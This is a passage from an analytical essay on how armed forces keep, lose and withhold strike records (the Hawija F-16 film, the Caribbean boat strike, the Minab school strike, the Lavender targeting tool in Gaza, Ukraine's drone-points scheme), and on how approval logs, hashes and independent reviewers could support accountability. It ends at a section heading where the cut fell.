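|---|---|
| 3 June 2015, 05:50 | The F-16 films the damage |
| 3 June 2015, 07:57 | The detachment in Jordan saves 4 minutes 25 seconds of the film |
| By 30 June 2016 | Leeuwarden air base has a copy |
| 16 August 2021 | The Sorgdrager commission first asks for the film |
| 5 October 2021 | The ministry lists it as "present (classified)" |
| 16 November 2022 | The ministry tells the commission that the film was overwritten |
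| 22 February 2024 | A ministry official gains remote access to the folder containing the film |
| 27 January 2025 | The commission publishes its report without having seen the film |
| 24 March 2025 | The newspaper de Volkskrant questions the film's disappearance |
| 26 March 2025 | The ministry finds the film |

An F-16 records over its old video on later flights. The detachment's rule was to save clips only from missions on which a pilot had used a weapon, from one minute before the attack to one minute after. Somebody saved the damage film despite this rule but put it in the attack's folder, which was dated the previous day, so a search of the archive under 3 June found nothing. The commission added to the confusion in February 2022 by asking for images from 4 June.

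That summer the official in charge of the Hawija file asked the base at Leeuwarden about the second flight. He told the base to leave out "weapon system video", because he already had film of the attack, and the base apparently left out the entire video folder. The official, an experienced F-16 pilot who knew how the recorders worked, inferred that the next flight had overwritten the second flight's film, and the ministry passed this on to the commission as fact. His successor later had access to the folder but did not know that anyone had been looking for the film. Neither did another employee, who had come across it in 2023.

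The detachment had put 26 seconds of the missing film into a compilation that the ministry showed to four successive defence ministers and gave to the prosecutors and the commission itself. Nobody recognised the daytime shots as missing footage.

Brekelmans (2025), the defence minister, told parliament about the discovery the next day and offered its members a confidential viewing. The Sorgdrager commission complained that the ministry had withheld a crucial source, and in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Socialist Party accused the government of lying. The Commissie Brouwer found no evidence that anyone had deliberately held the film back and blamed an unfortunate series of coincidences. Its account is detailed and persuasive, but the records it relied on were incomplete. Some systems had deleted accounts 20 days after their users left, and others had not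 logged traffic in 2015. A trace on a computer at Volkel air base showed that someone had opened the film's folder on 9 March 2023, but the investigators could not find out who.

The film was less informative about the damage than the pictures a US drone took that morning. But the detachment had it days before the US assessment arrived, so it could help show what the Dutch knew at first. The inquiries interpreted the film differently. The Sorgdrager commission saw destruction reaching into residential areas. The investigators who cleared the commander agreed that the damage was extensive, but saw normal life resuming and no sign of civilian casualties.

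A hash registered when the detachment saved the film would have shown that a copy existed outside the aircraft's recorder, and the official could not have assumed that the next flight had erased the only one. Finding the copy would have required a catalogue of the place and time each video showed and where every copy was kept. A search by hash would have missed the 26 seconds in the compilation, because the detachment had cut and edited them. The Commissie Brouwer traced those clips through the editing software's logs, which preserved their connection to the original film.

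A log of deletions would also have helped. If every deletion required a signed entry, the official would have had to look for one before writing that the film was gone, and finding none would have been a reason to keep searching. A signed access log would have identified the account that opened the folder at Volkel, though not the user's reason.

### Retention periods

The Sorgdrager commission first asked for the film more than six years after the strike, whereas Altmann expects treaty inspectors to ask within about a year. If a treaty had let states delete their files after two years, the Netherlands could have destroyed the film in June 2017 without breaking any rule. Retention periods therefore have to be long enough for courts and parliamentary inquiries, which start late and take years, as well as for treaty inspectors.

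Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would leave more secrets to steal. A compromise is to keep the files from every strike for a fixed period, with an automatic hold on deleting any related files as soon as anyone reports possible civilian deaths. At Hawija, the commander's phone call would have started the hold while the recorders still contained both flights in full. At Baghuz, an analyst's chat message could have started it within minutes. The hold would have to cover every unit involved, including secret ones, and a task force that controlled its own storage could still ignore it.

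Inquiries also need retention rules for their own papers. The Sorgdrager commission destroyed its interview records four weeks after publishing its report, as its protocol required. The film turned up about a month later, and when the commission reopened its work, it had to use an internal analysis of the interviews.

### Custody outside the chain of command

The squadron at Leeuwarden that received the mission files had no organised way of archiving them until 2021. Other copies were at Volkel. The ministry's central archive received the folder only in September 2024, two years after the Sorgdrager commission had asked it for the film. The commission depended on ministry staff to know what existed and where, but the ministry gave inquiries only what they asked for, to avoid being accused of steering them.

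The Dutch system came close to independent custody of the video evidence in 2015. On 4 June, the detachment briefed a military police officer whose report would go to the prosecutors, and showed him the attack video directly from the recorders, which still held the whole flight. If he had taken sealed copies of that video and the damage film, the prosecutors would have had both from the start, and the ministry's later mistake would have mattered much less.

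Secrecy is the main obstacle. In a lawsuit by survivors and relatives, the state refused to hand over damage assessments, partly because disclosure might strain relations with allies. The ministry also turned down requests to publish the footage, citing a general policy and without opening the folder. A custodian could hold an encrypted copy that it could not watch, with the key split between the ministry and a court. This would protect against loss, but the ministry could still block access by withholding its part of the key. The arrangement would also not cover records that only an ally holds. The ministry received the annexes to the US investigation of Hawija in April 2020, almost five years after the strike, following freedom of information efforts by news organisations.

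### Penalties for missing and late records

Garrett found failures to follow policy at several levels of command, but the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action* reports that nobody was punished. A law against destroying or hiding evidence would probably not have applied to anyone in the Dutch case, because the Commissie Brouwer found no intent. Punishing staff for losing records by accident could give them a reason to hide the loss.

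A penalty on the institution may work better. A court could presume that a missing video supports the claimant unless the armed force can show how it lost the file, just as treaty inspectors could count a missing file as a failed check. This would give the ministry a reason to pay for a proper archive. The penalty would sometimes be unfair, and it would have to be severe enough that a force gained nothing by losing damaging footage.

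Preventing late reports requires a deadline that someone outside the force can see. Under a 2020 agreement, the Dutch ministry has to inform parliament within a week of opening an internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties. But the ministry can put off telling parliament by not opening an investigation.

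## The 2025 boat strike and the 2026 Minab school strike: records kept from the public

The Dutch defence ministry failed to produce the Hawija video because its staff thought it no longer existed. In two recent American cases, the Pentagon knows it has the records and decides who may see them. Some legislators have watched the video of the attack on a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025. The Pentagon's investigation of the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 was still secret in mid-October, more than seven months later.

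### Two strikes on one boat

The boat was the first target in a US campaign against vessels that the Trump administration accuses of carrying drugs. President Trump announced 11 deaths that day. Reporters later learned that the first strike had left two men alive at the wreck and that a second strike had killed them.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, approved the operation, and Admiral Frank Bradley, a special operations commander, ordered the second strike. Hegseth said that he watched the first strike live, left for another meeting and heard about the second one afterwards. According to Deseret News (2025), Hegseth has backed Bradley's decision. In November 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied it, and legislators who questioned Bradley behind closed doors in December said that Bradley denied it too. Video from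 an aircraft cannot show whether Hegseth gave that order. Establishing that would take a recording of the conversation, or at least a note written before the first missile hit.

Legislators who watched the video agree that it shows two men and a capsized, wrecked boat, but they disagree about what the men were doing. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, saw two people in clear distress with no means of getting away. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs so that they could carry on. Both descriptions could fit the same footage, since a man pushing at an upturned hull may be trying to save the cargo or only himself.

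The disagreement matters because the law protects the shipwrecked. Additional Protocol I defines them as people in peril at sea, after a misfortune to themselves or their vessel, who refrain from any act of hostility. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon's own law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that experts consider killing survivors in follow-on strikes to be at odds with military law. To defend the second strike, the Pentagon has to argue that the men were still taking part in hostilities, or that the wreck was itself a lawful target and their deaths were incidental. Because cocaine is not a weapon, the first argument is hard to sustain if all the men did was try to right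 a boat.

All this assumes that the law of armed conflict applies. The administration says the United States is at war with drug cartels, and many lawyers reject that. If those lawyers are right, the men on the boat were criminal suspects, and the first strike was as unlawful as the second. No one could settle that dispute from an approval record. The video could show whether the boat could still move, whether the men signalled for help, whether other boats were near and how long the commanders watched before they fired again. The reported interval was more than half an hour, so the officers had far longer to recognise a shipwreck than the operator in the farm track example had to notice raised hands.

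Hegseth refused to publish the footage and showed it only to members of the two armed services committees (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). He called the full video top secret and said withholding it followed long-standing policy. Trump had first said he would have "no problem" with its release, then backed away.

Despite the policy, the Pentagon still publishes other footage of the same campaign, announcing many of the attacks with selected clips on social media. The public cannot tell what happened before or after these clips. The totals are also uncertain. Stassis counts 64 disclosed strikes and at least 191 deaths up to 16 June 2026, while the Associated Press reported at least 211 deaths two days later.

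### The school in Minab

US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, during classes on the first morning of the US–Israeli war against Iran. Press reports put the dead at more than 165, but the local prosecutor's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) from Crust News, a small news site. That article reports two missiles, while *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, implies three. The launch records would presumably settle the number quickly.

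This strike targeted a place rather than identified individuals. A Tomahawk flies to a location that planners have chosen beforehand, so nobody had to look at a person on a screen and decide whether he was a fighter. A rule that a human must confirm each attack on a human target might not have applied. Even if it had, the strike could have complied with it. Somebody presumably approved the target, and the missiles went where their planners sent them, so a tamper-proof record of the approval would have shown nothing wrong.

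According to a preliminary finding first reported by The New York Times and relayed by Crust News, the error began earlier, with coordinates that US Central Command took from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The entry still listed the school as part of the compound, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. ABC News also reports that people familiar with the early findings blamed outdated intelligence. Press TV, citing CNN, adds that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the database that target information was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an interest in that story, and the documents that would confirm it are secret.

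If it is true, the warning is the most valuable record of the strike, because a warning that somebody read and dismissed would show that the danger was known before the launch, while an old database entry alone might point to a clerical failure years earlier. An approval record for an attack on a place therefore needs the date of the newest imagery, the date of the last check, any warning shown on the screen, and the signature of whoever overrode it, with a reason.

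Suppose planners prepare 1,000 targets for the first day of a war and the software flags 300 of them for rechecking. If an officer clears each flag separately, an investigator gets 300 decisions with times and reasons. If he can clear them all with one click, she gets one signature and can conclude that nobody rechecked the school. Both records are authentic, but the second is more damning, which gives a force some reason not to keep it.

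The Maven targeting software's role in the Minab strike has not been established. Crust News, relaying a Bloomberg report of 15 October, writes that the unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI, but the outlet does not name a system. Maven is an obvious candidate because US forces use it throughout targeting. It might have put the school on a list by copying the old database entry, ranked it among the urgent targets, or hidden a warning that a human analyst would have seen. It might also have worked correctly while planners assumed that it had checked something it never checks. Who or what was at fault differs in each case, and investigators would need records of the data the software received, its version, and what it displayed to the people who approved the strike to determine which occurred.

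### An investigation without a publication date

Officials seem to have known within hours who fired, according to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which cites officials involved in the internal investigation. Yet in March, after footage had shown a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, Trump said that Iran had done it. He also suggested that Iran could have obtained one. The footage came from outside the Pentagon and served as an independent record. It identified the weapon while the official records stayed closed, but it could not show who had approved the target or on what data.

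The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, promised to make the findings public once the investigation was finished. The Associated Press reported in June that investigators were believed to have finished in May. Two reports relaying CNN differ on a separate review of the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes it as delayed, while Crust News writes that nobody ever ordered it. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and kept others from looking into it. If so, information was kept from cleared analysts inside the US government as well as from the public.

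According to the Bloomberg report, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the findings would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Rules on protecting military secrets do not explain a delay tied to an election. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the administration did not want to remind voters of the strike.

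In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that the report was not credible. The Pentagon holds whatever evidence might support that reply.

### Congress and the travel budget

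PBS reported in December 2025 that members of Congress are cleared by virtue of their office and don't need an ordinary security clearance, so the obstacle to their seeing the boat video was the Pentagon's decision, not the video's classification. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but only if a majority supports them. It instead used the defence secretary's travel money as a smaller and more personal form of pressure.

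The first attempt to obtain the records became law in December 2025. The defence authorisation act for 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees the unedited video of the boat strikes. This Is Tucson notes that the act also asked for the orders behind the strikes. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the pressure had "found purchase", because Hegseth was due to give the committees the 2 September video on the day the Senate passed the bill.

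Six months later the Senate's committee was asking for unedited video again. The closed-door screening evidently did not satisfy legislators, and it covered only one of more than 60 attacks. The new bill, for 2027, would limit Hegseth's office to 25 per cent of its travel money until he delivered the boat footage and several "unredacted civilian harm investigations". These include the investigations of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in April 2025, one of which killed at least 70 people at a port. The bill also calls for all relevant supporting documents. These matter because a final report may mention a warning in one sentence, while the supporting file would show its wording and who saw it.

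The 2026 act withheld 25 percent of the travel money, and the new Senate text would withhold 75 percent. Either amount is tiny compared with a defence act that authorised 901 billion dollars. The threat can embarrass a secretary and inconvenience his staff, but a secretary who expected the documents to end his career would probably accept fewer trips.

The 2027 bill has also stalled. The Senate committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 in June. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the required three-fifths majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked it to protest against the handling of the war. As a side effect, this delayed the strongest available demand for the Minab file.

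The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 that month (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee Democrats say it requires a report on the Minab investigation and the boat strikes. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, offered an amendment with the Senate version's 25 per cent limit. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, still cites the defence bill by its Senate number. The stricter limit will not take effect until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

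Even if a condition were enacted, Congress would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that a video was complete, unless the committees also received the recorder's own log. Future acts could require the Pentagon to file hashes of its strike videos with the committees before anyone knows which strikes will cause a scandal.

### Five grounds for secrecy

Armed forces rarely explain in detail why they classify a particular strike record. They usually have a mix of five concerns, some much more legitimate than others.

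Unedited video can reveal how good a sensor is. An enemy who knows the aircraft's height can work out from a single sharp frame what the camera could recognise, and numbers at the edge of the picture may give the zoom, range and position. Forces keep their cameras for years, so the harm lasts that long. But the Pentagon has already published clips from the boat campaign, so it could release the rest at the same quality with the numbers removed. It would have to let somebody check the original, since blurring could hide whether a man was waving. The concern hardly applies to Minab, where the central fact is reported to be the age of an image, because releasing a date would not reveal how good the satellite's camera is.

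Protecting sources is a stronger reason for secrecy. If an informant told the United States when the boat would leave and who would be on it, even a vague account might identify him to people who would kill him, and that danger does not fade after a year or two. This justifies withholding the intelligence behind the first strike, but it has little bearing on the second, because the men's actions at the wreck were visible from the air. In the Kunduz case, German prosecutors published a redacted decision that discussed an informant's reports at length without naming him, so some explanation is possible even when a source needs protection.

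Records also reveal tactics, such as how long an aircraft stays overhead, which munitions it carries and what makes a boat look suspicious. The boat campaign was still going on in June 2026, and smugglers could use such details to avoid the next attack. Iran could likewise learn from the Minab file which kinds of site are poorly described in the US database. These are good reasons to withhold parts of a file for months, and perhaps for the length of a war, but not to hide how a force treats survivors. Enemies already know that the law requires a force to spare the shipwrecked, so a commander who has complied gives away no advantage by proving it.

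Public reports can easily leave out names to protect the people involved. A drone operator or a junior lawyer might face threats at home, and most readers need only know that "the legal adviser" objected. Investigators and courts need the real names, which a sealed record can keep for them. The case for anonymity is weaker for senior officers. Bradley's role became public within weeks of the first reports, and an officer who can order people's deaths has less claim to anonymity than the crew who carry out the order. If footage of two men's last minutes were published, it would reach their families, which is a decent reason to show it to investigators before the public, but not to withhold it from everyone.

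Officials are least likely to cite legal exposure as a reason for withholding the records, which might help a prosecutor, a foreign court or a claimant. It is not a valid reason under US rules, because President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of the law or prevent embarrassment. Early publication can, however, let witnesses adjust their stories or make a fair trial harder. That is a legitimate reason to delay publication while a prosecutor is working on a case, but not to withhold a finished administrative investigation when no case is in sight.

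Outsiders cannot tell why a record is withheld, because a page that exposes a satellite gets the same classification stamp as one that exposes a crime, often from the department whose conduct is in question. The Minab warnings are an extreme case. If the Pentagon released only their dates and wording, it would not compromise most intelligence methods, but it could show that commanders knew of the risk, which would make their conduct worse than negligence.

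### Who could look, and when

Closed briefings are the quickest remedy, since they can be held within days, need no new law and carry very little risk. But they settled little in the boat case. Legislators from the two parties left the same screening with opposite accounts, and voters could choose between them only by party. Those present may be unable to discuss details or bring their own analysts, and they cannot recheck the footage a month later. A committee that kept the file, or at least its hash, would be better able to detect the change if the Pentagon later published a shorter version.

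A cleared reviewer from outside the chain of command could watch the whole video and publish answers to a short list of questions agreed in advance, such as how long the men remained at the wreck, whether the boat could move, and whether anybody considered a rescue. For Minab, the reviewer could give the date of the last imagery, the number of warnings, and the rank of whoever dismissed them. None of these answers would require releasing classified images. They would also narrow the political argument between Himes and Cotton to how the facts should be interpreted.

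A reviewer of the Minab strike would need the power to search the targeting systems herself, with her own technical staff. The Sorgdrager commission had outside members and access to secret material, but it did not get the film of the Hawija strike because it had to ask the ministry for it. The reviewer would also need a guaranteed right to publish, because the Pentagon could otherwise withhold her report, as it has withheld its own. A government would have to appoint her before a strike goes wrong, since few governments would choose a demanding reviewer afterwards.

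Delayed release works better for tactics, which go out of date, than for sources or sensors, which may not. A delay with no fixed end amounts to a refusal, and Cooper's promise to publish when the investigation was complete let the Pentagon decide when that was. A statute could require a public summary 90 days after a strike with suspected civilian deaths and a fuller report after a year, and allow only a judge or reviewer to grant extensions. Under such a rule, the Minab summary would have been due on 29 May 2026, well before the election. Families would still wait a year for the details, and longer for some of them in a long war.

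Redaction can begin at once, though it works better on documents than on video. An editor can black out an informant's name and leave the sentence readable, but reducing a video's sharpness may remove the evidence. The larger problem is that the accused department decides what to redact. Sealing each field separately, as the warhead data exchange does, would prove that the visible parts are unaltered, but not that the hidden parts should be hidden. A judge or cleared reviewer would have to read the hidden parts, and should be able to order disclosure when they contain a warning that somebody ignored.

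## Lavender in Gaza: approvals reported to take about 20 seconds

One Israeli intelligence officer described normally spending about 20 seconds on each person listed in Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence tool used in Gaza, before authorising a bombing. The Israeli military says its rules require far more than that.

### What the officers said

Two linked Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the allegations on 3 April 2024. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

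According to these sources, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why Lavender had marked someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male. The army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. The army often bombed the targets at home at night, with their families present.

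The 20 seconds are one officer's estimate of a habit, and the 37,000 are people marked, not people attacked or killed.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published an analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they explain that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for likely membership of, or closeness to, a militant group. The software starts from a small number of confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them in data such as phone locations, payments and family ties. The army can then set a threshold above which everyone becomes a target. The rest of the population includes civilians and unknown fighters, so a high score shows resemblance to known militants but does not prove membership.

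### The military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to try to predict whether a person is one. Its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of striking it against the expected civilian harm.

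A longer account by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes three human decisions. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The account says nobody may treat a person's inclusion in Lavender as sufficient proof that he is a lawful target. The IDF also argues that the tools reduce mistakes by making relevant and recent intelligence easier for analysts to find.

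*NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Abraham and Szor write in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports a military official's reply that such witnesses had seen only the first of seven stages. After the first analysis, a second intelligence officer verifies the material, operational staff plan the strike, and military lawyers review the plan. A commander then decides, staff check the situation again just before the attack, and a separate unit assesses the result.

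This objection is serious because 20 seconds at one stage does not mean the whole decision took 20 seconds, and an analyst may not know that somebody later cancelled the strike. But most of the later stages concern how to strike and how much harm it would do to civilians. If the lawyers and the commander took the identification as settled, their signatures would add little evidence that the man was a fighter. An auditor would therefore need to know what each person in the chain had checked.

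The two sides also disagree about the rules. Abraham's sources say that skipping a thorough check was permitted, whereas the IDF says that a binding procedure forbids this. In its account, the IDF summarises the procedure without reproducing it, and says that the military updates it as needed. A dated copy of the version in force in October 2023, along with any orders that relaxed it, would settle much of this disagreement.

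### What outsiders have been able to confirm

The military's statements confirm that Lavender exists, that it contains data on suspected operatives and that analysts use it when identifying targets. The number of people marked, the error rate and the 20-second approval time rest on the officers' testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Woodcock and Rehak draw partly on the same journalism, so their analysis does not independently confirm it.

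The film adds witnesses, but Abraham co-directed it and had already published some of their testimony in his articles. The military also complained that the film cites no directives or records made at the time, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). It called the film's claims about strikes "general and unverifiable" because they include no specific targets, dates, locations or casualty figures. According to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*, the Guardian, which co-produced the film, replied that the investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources. The Guardian also said it was false to call the 24 participants junior officers.

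The military's objection to anonymous testimony without dates or places is reasonable, but the military controls the records that could confirm or refute the testimony. More witnesses may be hard to find. *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers in the film in October 2026.

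### What a log of 20-second approvals would show

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name and took no breaks could approve 180 names in an hour. Approving all 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, and would take ten officers less than three days.

If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, an hour's batch of 180 would contain about 18 people whom Lavender should not have marked. If 3 of those 18 were women and the officer refused only them, he would approve 177 people, including the 15 men marked wrongly. The log would contain 180 signed decisions with correct times, and the three refusals might look like evidence of scrutiny.

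In the Kunduz case, investigators could ask whether Colonel Klein had good reason to believe his informant. An officer who looked only at a target's name and sex would have little defence except the machine's output, which he knew to be wrong about one time in ten. A log could give a court valuable proof that he had opened nothing else, even if every signature on the approvals was genuine.

### Five measures and how they mislead

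An auditor with access to the logs could work out how long each officer viewed a case, how fast he worked, what material he opened, what share of recommendations he refused, and how many of his approvals later proved wrong. In the invented example below, four officers start from the same 180 names, 18 of them wrong. Before officer D sees the list, analysts spend hours on it and remove 16 of the wrong names.

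| Officer | Time per name | Files opened | Names refused | Wrong names among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checks only the person's sex | 20 seconds | None | 3 | 15 of 177 |
| B does the same, but leaves each file open while doing other work | 6 minutes | All | 3 | 15 of 177 |
| C refuses every tenth name to look careful | 20 seconds | None | 18 | About 16 of 162 |
| D confirms the analysts' work | 20 seconds | None | 0 | 2 of 164 |

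D looks the worst in the approval log but has by far the best result, while B looks the most diligent but does no better than A. The auditor also needs the analysts' logs, linked to the same names, to tell D from A. The software could detect some idle viewing by recording whether the officer scrolled, searched or played a recording, but an officer can scroll without reading.

Viewing time is more useful for ruling out a careful review than for proving one. If an officer was supposed to read a ten-page intelligence file he had not seen before, a logged viewing time of 20 seconds shows that he did not read it, while six minutes would show only that he had time to read it.

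The list of material the officer opened is more informative if it separates the evidence from Lavender's summary of it. An officer who reads only the summary cannot notice that Lavender has linked someone else's phone to the target. But the list omits some good checks made off screen, such as a call to a colleague who knows the family.

A refusal rate near zero is suspicious when the machine is known to be wrong in 10 per cent of cases and nobody has filtered its output. But a refusal rate of 10 per cent doesn't show that the reviewer caught the errors. If he refused 10 per cent of the names at random, about 10 per cent of the people he approved would still be wrong. The auditor therefore has to check whether the refused names were the wrong ones.

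Errors found after strikes are the most relevant evidence, but a force finds only the errors it looks for. The military says its assessments after strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). That is evidence of some checking, but it cannot give an error rate if the military reviewed those incidents because something already looked wrong. An auditor would need to re-examine a random sample of approvals. If 30 out of 300 had wrong identifications, the true rate would probably be between about 7 and 13 per cent. The auditor would also need evidence of who was killed, which the rubble of a family home may not provide.

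Averaging the pace of approvals over a day can be misleading. An officer who approves 40 names in 13 minutes and spends the rest of an eight-hour shift in meetings averages 12 minutes per name over the shift, so the log has to show the time between consecutive approvals.

The army's overall pace is even weaker evidence of how long each review took. By 10 November 2023, after 35 days of war, the Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, compares that total with fewer than half as many targets in the 51-day war of 2014. The 2023 total works out to about 430 a day. If each target took an officer an hour to review, 54 officers working eight-hour shifts could keep up, so the total does not prove that the reviews were hasty, though it does suggest pressure. Ben Daniel cites a press account in which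 Netanyahu, two days into the war, asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets rather than 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The NZ Herald reports that the target bank later ran low and that the army used Habsora, another AI tool, to refill it.

None of the five measures would detect an officer who looked carefully and still approved an unlawful strike. One officer told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was going about its normal life in the house and then approved the bombing. His log might show long viewing times and a lot of opened material.

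### Testing the reviewers directly

An auditor could learn more by giving officers old files, some with a planted error such as a phone that belongs to the target's cousin, and seeing who notices. An officer who usually spots half of such errors has about a 3 per cent chance of catching all five errors in a test, so even a short test can expose a weak reviewer. The test should use closed cases and be kept away from the live system, because if a false name slipped into a real target list, somebody might bomb that person.

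Officers who know they are being tested will take more care than usual. To see how they normally behave, the auditor could instead pick real approvals at random and show a second officer the same evidence without the machine's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the first officer had followed the machine, but agreement would be less conclusive because both officers might lack the same information.

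These tests could also show whether the simpler measures indicate good review. If officers who open the raw intelligence catch many more planted errors than those who do not, the auditor has grounds to rely on that measure in that unit. Without such a comparison, an auditor who sets a minimum viewing time or refusal rate is guessing at what good review looks like.

A passing score would also be easy to meet. If commanders required 60 seconds per name, officers would soon be approving names at 61 seconds, and if commanders required officers to open three documents, they would open the three shortest. An auditor would do better to use these measures to choose which approvals to re-examine, without announcing a passing score. Officers would still eventually learn what attracts attention, so the auditor would also need to choose some approvals at random.

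### The orders behind the approvals

If Abraham's sources are right, the most important decision about Lavender was the sweeping approval to adopt its lists, and a log of approvals for individual names would not record it. An investigator who had only the officers' signatures might blame the officers for a practice their superiors had authorised. She would also need the order, the name of whoever gave it and the evidence of accuracy that person relied on.

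The same goes for the threshold that Woodcock and Rehak describe. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80 and 25,000 score above 70. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 15,000 people, who resemble known militants less closely than the original 10,000. Approvals after the change might look exactly like earlier ones unless the record includes the target's score, the threshold in force and the name of whoever changed it.

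Logs could also help with the dispute over civilian deaths. A person in *NAZA* says that the army allowed 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative and 200 in one on a senior commander. The military denies ever giving such automatic authorisation. Its official suggested that the witness had confused permission with a threshold above which a more senior officer had to approve the strike. The records would look different under each explanation. Under the military's version, commanders would sometimes refuse a strike expected to kill 12 civilians because the target was unimportant, and requests above the threshold would carry a senior officer's decision. If commanders treated 20 as an allowance, they would approve nearly every strike below it, regardless of the target's importance. An auditor would need records of thousands of decisions, including refusals, to see the difference.

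## Small attack drones in Ukraine: video proof of strikes and recovered wreckage

In June 2026, Ukrainian forces confirmed more than 200,000 drone strikes on video. The state gives the units that carried out the strikes points, which they exchange for new equipment. The scheme shows that an army at war can document individual strikes in huge numbers. But Ukraine designed it to reward hits, and the files lack much of what an investigator would need.

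### How a strike earns points

The programme is officially called Army of Drones: Bonus, or ePoints for short. It began as a pilot in August 2024, according to NV, a Ukrainian news outlet. After a strike, the unit uploads its footage to Delta, the armed forces' digital battlefield system. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In the case it describes, one video came from the attack drone and cut out just before impact, and the other came from a surveillance drone that filmed the body.

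Analysts in Kyiv then check the clips on behalf of Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a team that reviews thousands of hits a day and classes each target as hit or destroyed. The analysts have reason to be strict, since the state gives out equipment for every false claim they accept.

Russian channels have spread a story that Ukrainian soldiers upload old or AI-generated clips to collect points. *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, found no evidence for the story and judged that its narrator's voice was almost certainly synthetic. Ukrinform adds that Delta has ways of verifying footage but does not describe them. Requiring two videos makes faking harder because both must show the same place, time and result, but it helps less if both cameras belong to the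 unit claiming the points.

In mid-2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, and Brave1 had just raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, an official account, says the reward for killing or injuring personnel doubled that September. Janes, a defence publisher, gives the new reward as 12 points. Ukraine now classifies the point values.

Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, an online shop with more than 800 products, and the state pays the manufacturer. In less than a year, more than 400 units ordered over 500,000 drones this way, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Their orders, which also included ground robots and electronic warfare equipment, totalled more than 33 billion hryvnias.

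### What the totals cover

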